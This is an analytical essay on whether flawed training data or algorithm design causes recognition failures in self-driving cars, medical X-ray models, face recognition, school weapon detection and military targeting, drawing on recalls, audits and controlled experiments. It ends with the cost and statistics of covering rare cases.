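In January 2018, another Model S using Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California. The NTSB included driver inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause of both crashes. Even if poor recognition created the danger, an attentive driver could have responded to it.

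People who blame the data often cite collisions with emergency vehicles. In *AI flaws could make your next car racist*, Kim (2021), a computer scientist at Yale, discussed a dozen reported collisions between Teslas and emergency vehicles. He acknowledged that they had various causes, but argued that a major one was the software's limited exposure to flashing lights and vehicles on the shoulder. The argument is plausible, but he made it in a newspaper opinion piece and reported no test of it.

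Collisions with parked vehicles have another plausible explanation. Driver-assistance systems that use radar often ignore stationary objects, because road signs and bridges also reflect radar and would otherwise cause constant false alarms. Training on more photographs of fire engines would not change this rule. The US regulator's inquiry into these crashes led to a recall of about two million Teslas in December 2023, but the remedy strengthened the alerts that keep drivers attentive, so it did not test either explanation.

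### When the camera can't see

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has also investigated a newer Tesla system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 to find out how well FSD detects and responds to reduced visibility. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the inquiry followed four crashes, including one in which a Model Y killed a pedestrian.

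In March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, and it lists nine crashes, one fatal. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, an engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall.

Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, and FSD now relies only on cameras. If glare or fog completely hides a pedestrian from the camera, the network has nothing to recognise, however good its training data. Such errors are unavoidable without another sensor. If the pedestrian is faintly visible, more training pictures taken in fog might help.

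But the inquiry is mainly about FSD's warning system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well and alert the driver. NHTSA found evidence that it sometimes failed to do so or warned too late. In some crashes FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. If Tesla trained the warning system on pictures, more examples of glare and dust could improve it, even though the fault begins with the sensor. Tesla has updated the warning software, but according to Jalopnik, the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

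One online commentator went further and argued that weak cameras explained much of Tesla's difficulty with self-driving. He or she said Waymo's lidar gave its cars an easier task than a human driver has, while Tesla's low-resolution cameras gave its cars a harder one, like driving with poor eyesight and no glasses. Tesla's struggles would then be weak evidence about the quality of its neural networks. Another commentator disagreed and blamed building driving software from many separate modules and special rules instead of training one network for the whole task.

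Neither commentator had a controlled comparison. Waymo and Tesla differ in their maps, software and areas of operation as well as their sensors, so the gap between them doesn't show how much lidar helps. Better sensors can supply information that a camera lacks, but the rest of the system still has to use it correctly. Uber's car hit Herzberg in Tempe even though its lidar had detected her more than five seconds earlier.

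### Poles, gates and floods

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates driverless taxis. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* counts Waymo's December 2025 recall over school buses as the company's fourth in two years. For Waymo, a recall usually means a software update, because the company owns the cars.

The earlier recalls involved several kinds of mistake. In early 2024, Waymo recalled its software after two cars hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling at an unusual angle. The software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. In June 2024, the company recalled 672 cars after one hit a utility pole in Phoenix. The software had given the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of the harm a collision would do, and the car's map showed no hard edge between the road and the pole. Waymo changed both the scoring and the map.

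If Waymo's software learned its damage scores from examples, training data could have contributed to the low score, but it would not explain the missing edge on the map. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. These collisions look more like a recognition problem, because such objects are thin and easy to miss, although a system can also detect a chain and wrongly treat it as something the car can drive through.

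A later recall involved a hazard that the cars could detect. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reported in May 2026 that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles, which might slow down for standing water on faster roads but not stop. On 20 April, an empty Waymo encountered an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The company first responded that day by restricting driving in bad weather and updating its maps. These measures reduce the number of floods the cars encounter without teaching them anything new about water.

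### The school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, school officials in Austin and Atlanta reported that Waymo's cars were driving past such buses. In many cases the cars had first slowed down or stopped, so their software had apparently detected the need to yield.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could treat the car as an obstruction and move it before the bus's lights stopped flashing. This is mainly a fault in the planning software, and training on perfectly labelled school buses would not remove the rule that moves the car out of a bus's way.

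Waymo updated the software by 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, but the violations continued. A letter from the Austin school district, published by NHTSA, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. In one case, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Some of the five may have happened before every car had the update, but CBS News reported a twentieth citation after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

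Waymo also collected more examples. In early December, the district lent it a car park and seven school buses of different makes, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. In a statement to Fox 7 Austin, reported in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company called this "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" and said its performance had already improved materially since the software changes. A district official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations occurred after the tests.

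This is weak evidence against collecting data. Four hours in one car park yields only a narrow set of pictures, and Waymo may not have had time to train on them and update its cars before the next violations. The episode does show that collecting examples did not immediately fix the problem. Waymo's interest in light patterns also suggests that it saw recognition as part of the problem, despite the explanation it gave for the recall.

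The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a different failure. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

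These findings are preliminary, but a person made the immediate mistake. The car could have stayed where it was if Waymo's software had identified the signals confidently, or if the company had required a second opinion before moving past a possible school bus. Better training data might have helped the software identify the signals, and a change in the operating rules might have provided the second opinion.

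In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency wants to identify the causes of the later incidents.

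Waymo says it has significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The company has not attributed the improvement to new training data, and changes to the planning software or remote assistance could also have produced it.

### Tests that vary the pedestrian

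Tests with dummies can isolate a cause better than crash reports can. In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US insurers, tested automatic emergency braking at night on a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached a dummy crossing the road, and the researchers varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. The Subaru avoided the dummy in all but one run. The Honda and the Mazda hit it in most runs, and they did worse when the dummy wore reflective strips, which make a person easier for drivers to see.

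The car and the scene stayed the same while the clothes changed, so the clothes must have caused the difference, but the test can't show why. The training pictures may have included too few people in reflective clothing, the bright strips may have upset the camera's exposure, or the strips may have broken up the outline that the network relied on. To test the first explanation, a manufacturer would have to retrain its detector with pictures of reflective clothing and change nothing else. The Subaru used two cameras and no forward radar, while the other two cars combined a camera with radar, so adding a type of sensor did not guarantee better braking.

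In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) sorted pedestrians in a large public driving dataset by lighter or darker skin and compared how well standard detectors found them. The detectors did worse on people with darker skin. Neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view of pedestrians explained the difference.

Wilson and colleagues also changed the loss so that errors on darker-skinned pedestrians counted for more, which reduced the gap. As with the pasted birds, the same pictures could produce a fairer detector, but only after people had labeled the pedestrians by skin tone. The detectors were research models from before 2019, so their scores don't measure how well a car on sale today detects pedestrians.

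Later work found a larger gap for age. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight research detectors and found that they missed children more often than adults, by about 20 percentage points. The gap between people with darker and lighter skin was about 7.5 points, and the gap between men and women was small. Children are shorter, so they occupy fewer pixels than adults at the same distance. Some of the age gap may therefore come from camera resolution rather than a shortage of children in the training data. Comparing children with adults who appear the same height in the image would help separate the two causes.

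Lighting similarly complicates the results for skin tone. Dark skin or a dark coat against an unlit background gives a camera less contrast, so a detector trained on equal numbers of people with lighter and darker skin could still do worse on those with darker skin. More training pictures would only partly solve this problem, whereas better headlights or an infrared camera would supply new information.

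Developers sometimes fill gaps in their data with computer-generated pictures. Kim warned that this could introduce a new bias, because the graphics software was designed to depict pale skin and straight hair and renders dark skin and Afro-textured hair poorly. He gave examples from the film industry and from companies that sell synthetic pictures of people, but did not measure the effect on a pedestrian detector. Testing detectors on photographs of real people would be a sensible precaution, whatever the source of the training pictures.

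### A driving dataset with missing labels

The clearest data flaw in this field is in a public collection of 15,000 driving pictures from Udacity, an online education company, though nobody has linked the collection to a crash. VentureBeat reported in 2020 that Brad Dwyer, founder of the computer-vision company Roboflow, had found missing labels in about 5,000 of the pictures, or 33%. Annotators had overlooked thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists. The collection also had labels for objects that were not there, duplicate rectangles, and rectangles far too large for their objects.

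Missing labels train a detector to ignore real objects. The harm depends on the detector and on the proportion of labels missing for each kind of object. The 33% figure doesn't give that proportion, because a picture with twenty labelled cars and one unlabelled car counts the same as a picture with no labels at all. Roboflow planned to train several architectures on both the original labels and its corrected version, which would isolate the effect of the labels.

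Udacity replied that it had made the dataset only for teaching and had never claimed the labels were complete. It added that Waymo and others had since published better datasets for real-world use. Udacity's own car ran only on a closed test track. But thousands of students had used the pictures alongside an open-source driving project, so the errors may have spread into other people's models.

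## What do failures in medicine, face recognition and weapon detection show?

Some of the clearest evidence about what causes recognition failures comes from chest X-rays, because medical researchers can often retrain the models they study, which crash investigators can rarely do. Retraining is possible because hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of X-rays for research and many of the models are easy to rebuild.

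### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested the networks on new patients from the same places and on patients from a hospital network in Indiana. They scored each network by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it rates a randomly chosen sick patient's X-ray as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy patient's. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

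| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network scored 0.931 on the mixed test but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. Many of the comparisons in the mixed test were between a sick patient at one hospital and a healthy patient at the other. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so knowing the hospital helps a lot in telling these patients apart. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861.

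Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. It could identify the hospital from the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but also from most other parts of the image.

Even a model built for one hospital might take such a shortcut. Another network correctly separated Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards in all 6,254 test pictures. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the pictures by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

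To test whether differences in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Overall, 5% of the patients in each dataset had pneumonia. Only the split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
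| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When a patient's hospital was a stronger predictor of the disease, the networks scored better on new patients from the same two hospitals and tended to score worse in Indiana. The algorithm and the number of pictures stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the imbalance in the data caused the networks to rely on which hospital a picture came from. The size of the harm is less certain because the Indiana collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

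Labelling also explained part of the natural difference between the hospitals. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, but its labelling software counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

### COVID-19 detectors

Many early systems for detecting COVID-19 learned from datasets with an even worse flaw. All the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this type from 408 positive X-rays, taken from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They also built a second dataset, with positive and negative X-rays both from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

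DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks' AUC fell from 0.992 on new X-rays from the training sources to 0.76 on the other dataset. When the datasets were swapped, it fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about 47% and 60% of their apparent advantage over guessing. The researchers had expected the Spanish dataset to be safer, but its positive X-rays came from several hospitals and its negative ones from a single hospital in a different period.

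They then tested other explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem, so model size was not the cause. The two datasets also defined COVID-19 differently, since X-rays in journals usually show visible signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 didn't close the gap.

The researchers got more specific evidence by editing the X-rays. In one example, they moved the left-right marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one, and the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only about 4 in 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

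It is hard for an algorithm to compensate for a dataset like this. One common method trains a network to ignore the source of each picture, but when the source and the disease coincide exactly, the network can't ignore one without ignoring the other. The same problem arises when every cow in a collection stands on grass. The X-rays did contain real signs of COVID-19, though. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones, it changed the lungs as well as the markers. An algorithm that gave more weight to the lungs might have done better with the same pictures.

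DeGrave said that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", according to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the researchers worked. Hospitals usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

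### Patients hidden inside a label

Some shortcuts are present in every hospital, so testing at a new one doesn't reveal them. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. The usual treatment is a drain, a tube through the chest wall, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one. The network's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 obscured the network's worse performance on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

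Hidden stratification occurs when a single label covers several groups that differ in appearance and medical importance, and nobody has labelled the groups separately. One network, for example, found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

Networks sometimes did worse on a common group than on a rarer one. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", metal implants made up 11% of the abnormal cases, and a network detected them with an AUC of 0.98. Degenerative joint disease made up 43%, but the network's AUC for it was only 0.76. The disease is harder to see, and only 60% of these cases had been labelled abnormal. Collecting more X-rays with the same kind of labels might not improve detection much.

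Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined finished models, so they could only suggest causes. Jones and Glocker trained new models to test the effect of wrong labels. They used eleven pairings of a medical dataset with a patient characteristic, such as skin photographs with age. In each, they took one group of patients, such as the over-60s, and relabelled a random 25% of the sick ones as healthy. They trained classifiers on the original labels and on the altered labels, then tested both sets of classifiers on correct labels.

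The harm from wrong labels depended on how easily a network could recognise the affected group from the picture. When the AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9, the wrong labels did not significantly reduce accuracy, apparently because the network had to treat both groups alike and so learned from the other group's correct labels. If the group was easy to recognise, the network could learn a separate, wrong rule for it, and accuracy for that group fell. Groups were easy to recognise in chest X-rays, from which networks could identify sex, age and race with AUCs of at least 0.92.

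Group DRO and last-layer retraining, the methods that worked on the pasted birds, could also help with hidden groups if somebody labelled them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) argues that these methods ignore how hard it is to find the groups when patient records are missing or incomplete. Software can sometimes help find them. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues automatically sorted the collapsed-lung images by the network's internal features, they found a cluster with many errors in which only 17% of patients had drains, and one with few errors in which 84% did. The same method found nothing useful in the bone X-rays.

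### Have larger collections solved the problem?

These X-ray experiments used models from 2020 or earlier, but hospital-specific cues are still a problem. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven architectures on each of four public datasets of more than 100,000 X-rays each. The models performed substantially worse on the datasets they weren't trained on, and the drop depended more on the pair of training and test datasets than on the architecture. A classifier could still identify which dataset an X-ray came from almost perfectly.

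Large X-ray datasets can also have bad labels. Software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports, and in one example it labelled an X-ray "pneumonia" from a report that said there was no sign of pneumonia. Two radiologists reviewed a sample of the labels and disagreed with many of them.

Each of the four datasets came from a single hospital or health system, and Rafferty and Rajan trained on one at a time. Pooling several might have helped, although Compton and colleagues had found that adding data from a second hospital often lowered worst-group accuracy. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) tested pooling for breast X-rays. A network trained only on pictures from a screening programme had the highest AUC on new patients from that programme. Adding outside datasets to the training data lowered the AUC in every configuration,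 and adding more lowered it further, even though the researchers processed all the pictures in the same way.

The outside datasets had an unusually high share of abnormal cases, so a picture's source was again a clue to the diagnosis. This result is evidence against pooling datasets carelessly, but not against all multi-hospital datasets.

Data from extra hospitals can help if the algorithm uses it differently. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), a network first learned general features from several hospitals' X-rays without disease labels. The researchers froze these features and trained a simple pneumonia classifier on labelled X-rays from one hospital. Learning from several hospitals raised the AUC at a new hospital by about 0.095. This may work because the network learns its features without information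 about which hospital has more disease. A further step that hid the hospital's identity helped under some shifts but not others.

### Which faces do systems get wrong?

Face recognition has a similar history, but outsiders usually know much less about how companies trained the systems. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs mislabeled at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

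*Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (Miceli, Posada and Yang, 2021) notes that people often cite this as a classic case of under-representation in data. Under-representation may be the cause, but the audit tested finished products and couldn't separate the effects of their training data from those of their algorithms. A follow-up in 2019 found that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%. The gap was therefore avoidable, but the follow-up couldn't identify which change had narrowed it.

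Most uses of face recognition involve matching, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 matching algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. False matches, in which an algorithm mistakes two different people for the same person, were often 10 to 100 times more common in some groups than in others. They were generally most common among people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had more false matches than men.

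Some algorithms developed in China reversed part of this pattern, with low rates of false matches for East Asian faces. This may be because developers train on the faces they can most easily collect. NIST considered this explanation plausible but did not test it, and Chinese and Western developers may also have used different algorithms. A few of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable differences in false match rates between demographic groups when searching a large database.

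Face recognition systems that police use still have much higher error rates for some groups than for others. In December 2025 the British government published a National Physical Laboratory test of the software that searched the country's police database. At one setting, the false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. It was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

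These figures depend on the match threshold as well as the network. According to The Guardian, police leaders raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then lowered it again after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The government said it had bought a replacement algorithm that showed no significant bias in independent tests.

### The dispute between LeCun and Gebru

In June 2020, people on Twitter shared the results of PULSE, a research program that turns a blurred face into a sharp one. Given a blurred photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a white man's face. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that machine-learning systems are biased when their data is biased. He said PULSE had learned from a collection of mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

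Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades* who co-led Google's ethical AI team at the time, replied that she was tired of this framing and that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to biased datasets. LeCun said he had been explaining this particular result, and that bias matters more in a deployed product than in a research paper.

Miceli and colleagues quote an interview in which Gebru said the wider problem includes "the power dynamics of who has data, who doesn't have data". They add that collecting more pictures of dark-skinned people might make recognition more accurate but also make surveillance of those people more effective. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what ‘algorithmic bias’ is* summarises the computer scientist Deborah Raji's argument on Twitter that developers also introduce bias when they define the task, design the model and choose how to evaluate it, and that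 users can introduce more. For example, judges in Kentucky were more likely to override software's recommendation of bail when the defendant was Black.

LeCun and Gebru were partly answering different questions. He was explaining why a network produced a particular face, and she was talking about why machine learning harms people. Experiments can test whether biased data is enough to explain a gap in accuracy, but they can't settle whether the police should use face recognition.

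In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam and colleagues (2021) trained networks on different mixtures of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. Networks trained only on African faces had more equal accuracy across the four groups than networks trained on equal numbers of each, and mixtures with extra African faces were also fairer than the balanced one. This supports LeCun's view that the choice of training faces matters, but it contradicts the common assumption that balancing the numbers is the best remedy. A smaller accuracy gap between groups doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy for everyone, though.

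Dooley and colleagues (2023) kept the training pictures fixed and changed the algorithm. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, they searched many combinations of architecture, loss function and training settings for networks that were both accurate and fair. On two widely used collections of celebrity faces, the search found networks that were more accurate and had smaller performance gaps between men's and women's faces than standard architectures, including those with existing methods for reducing bias.

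They concluded that bias is inherent in the architectures themselves, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. As with the cows, changing the data might also have reduced the bias. The search also required labels for the sex of the people in the pictures to measure the gap. But the result shows that a developer with a skewed dataset can still make choices that leave the output more or less biased, so it is hard to blame the data alone.

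### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been holding an empty crisp packet. Omnilert's software, which scans the school system's security cameras for guns, flagged the packet as a possible weapon. Armed police arrived, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him.

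The model wrongly gave a crisp packet a high score for "gun". It may have been trained on too few pictures of people holding harmless objects, which would be an example of the negative set bias that Torralba and Efros described. It may instead have relied too much on the position of the hands, or the picture may have been too poor to distinguish the packet from a gun. Without the training data or a retrained model, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

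The alert threshold determined whether that score reached a person. Guns are so rare in schools that even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. If 1,000 cameras each check one picture a second for seven hours a day, they check about 25 million pictures daily, so an error rate of one in ten million would still cause two or three false alarms a day. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but increase the chance of missing a real gun. Omnilert said its system had worked as intended, because it is designed to send possible threats to people for rapid checking.

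The school system's security staff reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal did not realise this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. A better detector might have prevented the incident, but a clear message that the alert had been cancelled would have too.

### Missiles seen from above

Military cases are harder to study because little about them is public. In December 2021 the news site Defense One reported on an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets. The program had learned from data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time, although its confidence in its answers was still 90%.

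Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, said the algorithm was not at fault because the Air Force had trained it on the wrong data. He may be right that overhead views would have helped, but the angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed at once, and he reported no version retrained on better pictures. The program's misplaced confidence also points to the algorithm. A program that reported lower confidence on unfamiliar views would still have failed to identify the missiles, but it would have given an operator some warning.

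*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, argues that war is especially likely to produce data unlike the data used to build a system. Weather and damage degrade the sensors, conditions change quickly, and an enemy has reason to hide or deceive. Developers can know that the system will fail on such data without being able to predict when or how. More varied training data would help with bad weather, but an enemy can respond to whatever the system has learned. The report supports this argument with reasoning and examples, not with experiments that compare the effects of data and algorithms.

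### How well is the cause established?

The evidence is strongest in medicine. Zech and colleagues changed only the share of sick patients from each hospital, and Jones and Glocker changed only the labels. Both changes affected the resulting models as predicted, which shows that flawed data can cause such failures. There is less evidence about algorithms. Changing the architecture made little difference in the X-ray studies, but few of them tried a different training objective.

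Researchers have experimented with both the choice of pictures and the choice of algorithm in face recognition, and each changed the gaps, but these experiments used research models. The official tests measure real products much more thoroughly but provide little evidence about causes, so the link between a commercial system's errors and its training data is usually an inference.

There is no comparable public experiment for weapon detection and targeting. The crisp packet and missile cases show that recognition failed, and the Baltimore County record also shows how people turned a false alarm into an armed search. Simpson confidently blames the data, but has less evidence for that than the X-ray studies have for their more cautious conclusions.

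## Can data collection cover rare cases?

General Simpson believes the Air Force trained its missile program on the wrong data. If he is right, the obvious remedy is to collect the right data, which may be practical for overhead views of a known missile. Collecting data is much harder when a situation is so rare that cameras almost never record it, or when nobody has thought of it yet.

### The arithmetic of rare situations

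Suppose a fleet of cars records a person in a wheelchair crossing a road in fog once in every million images, and a network needs 1,000 examples to learn what this looks like. Engineers would have to search about a billion images to find that many. Software can do most of the searching, but the most convenient tool is the current detector, which is bad at recognising this kind of image.

A situation that appears once in a million images would cause few errors, but 1,000 such situations together make up one image in every thousand. These many rare situations are called the long tail. A random collection of a million images would miss about 370 of the 1,000 situations, because the chance of missing any one of them is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. Three million images would still miss about 50. There are also many rare situations because ordinary conditions combine. For example,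 three unrelated conditions that each occur in 1% of images occur together in one image in a million.

Testing has a similar problem. If a detector fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n separate trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A detector that finds all 3,000 pedestrians in a test could therefore still miss one in a thousand. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a million would take about three million pedestrians without a single miss. The formula assumes that the trials are independent, so thirty video frames of the same person count for little more than one.

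### Steady gains from exponential growth

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how well models handle a thing depending on how often it appeared in training. They took 4,029 "concepts", mostly objects, from 27 test sets. For each one they counted the training pictures in which both the caption and a separate image-tagging network indicated that the concept was present. They then compared the counts with the results of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. For CLIP, accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count:

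accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of pictures)

If each tenfold increase in pictures of a concept raised accuracy on it by ten points, going from 40% to 70% would take 1,000 times as many pictures. Zhu and colleagues had earlier seen a similar pattern in their much simpler detectors.

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models recognize common concepts better only because a large collection is more likely to contain near-copies of the test pictures. They removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a collection of 200 million and trained again. Accuracy fell substantially, but it still rose with the logarithm of the number of times a concept appeared in the training data. Accuracy rose in the same way for models trained entirely on computer-generated pictures and captions.

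These comparisons are between different concepts, though. The researchers didn't add pictures of one rare concept and measure the improvement, and rare concepts may be harder to recognize for other reasons. A worm snake, for example, looks much like other small snakes. The slope is therefore only a rough guide to how much adding pictures of worm snakes would improve recognition.

More than two thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the web collections, relative to the collections' size. Although their creators had gathered and filtered them differently, the collections largely lacked the same concepts. The correlation between two collections' concept counts ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. Downloading more of the web would therefore mostly add pictures of things that are already common.

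Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird, and called it "Let It Wag!". The 40 CLIP models they tried scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Larger models had a smaller gap, gaining about 1.6 points on the rare concepts for each point they gained on ImageNet. Part of the shortfall may therefore depend on network size, which is an algorithmic choice.

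### ObjectNet and diminishing returns

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to photograph objects in ways that ordinary collections leave out. The researchers paid people on Mechanical Turk to photograph things in their own homes. A phone app showed each worker an animated box with labelled sides and gave instructions on how to turn the object, which room to put it in and where to hold the camera. The app chose at random from 50 rotations, four rooms and three viewpoints. It never showed an example of the object, to avoid influencing which chair or teapot the worker picked.

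The final test set has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of household object. Six ImageNet-trained networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. People scored about 95% in a preliminary test. The networks' accuracy varied by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 points each for room and viewpoint. When Barbu and colleagues kept only the easier settings, the networks regained most of the lost accuracy.

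Some of the drop also came from giving the networks whole cluttered scenes. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) objected to this, arguing that a classifier should see only the object it has to name. According to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021), Borji found that showing the object in isolation removed a large part of the drop.

Barbu and colleagues concluded that more data helps but "the benefits eventually saturate", and that larger changes to the architecture might be needed. Boris Katz, one of the group, told MIT News that "there are diminishing returns" because nobody can view an object from every angle and in every context (*This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models*).

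ObjectNet's costs suggest how expensive it would be to cover rare cases. Workers took about a minute and a half per object at about $10 an hour, and the researchers discarded almost half of the pictures, so each usable one cost about 50 cents in pay. Fifty rotations, four rooms and three viewpoints make 600 combinations, or 187,800 across all 313 types of object. One picture of each combination would cost roughly $90,000, and 1,000 of each roughly $90 million. These estimates ignore lighting, clutter and differences between one teapot and another.

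Their experiments were a weak test of the claim about data, however. All six networks had been trained on ImageNet, so comparing them couldn't show what a larger collection would do. The researchers also retrained one network, ResNet-152, on some ObjectNet pictures. Its accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class and to 50% with 64. On other datasets, eight pictures per class had typically raised accuracy by about 37 percentage points. But they retrained only the last layer, which could not add information about how a chair looks from underneath if the earlier layers had never captured it.

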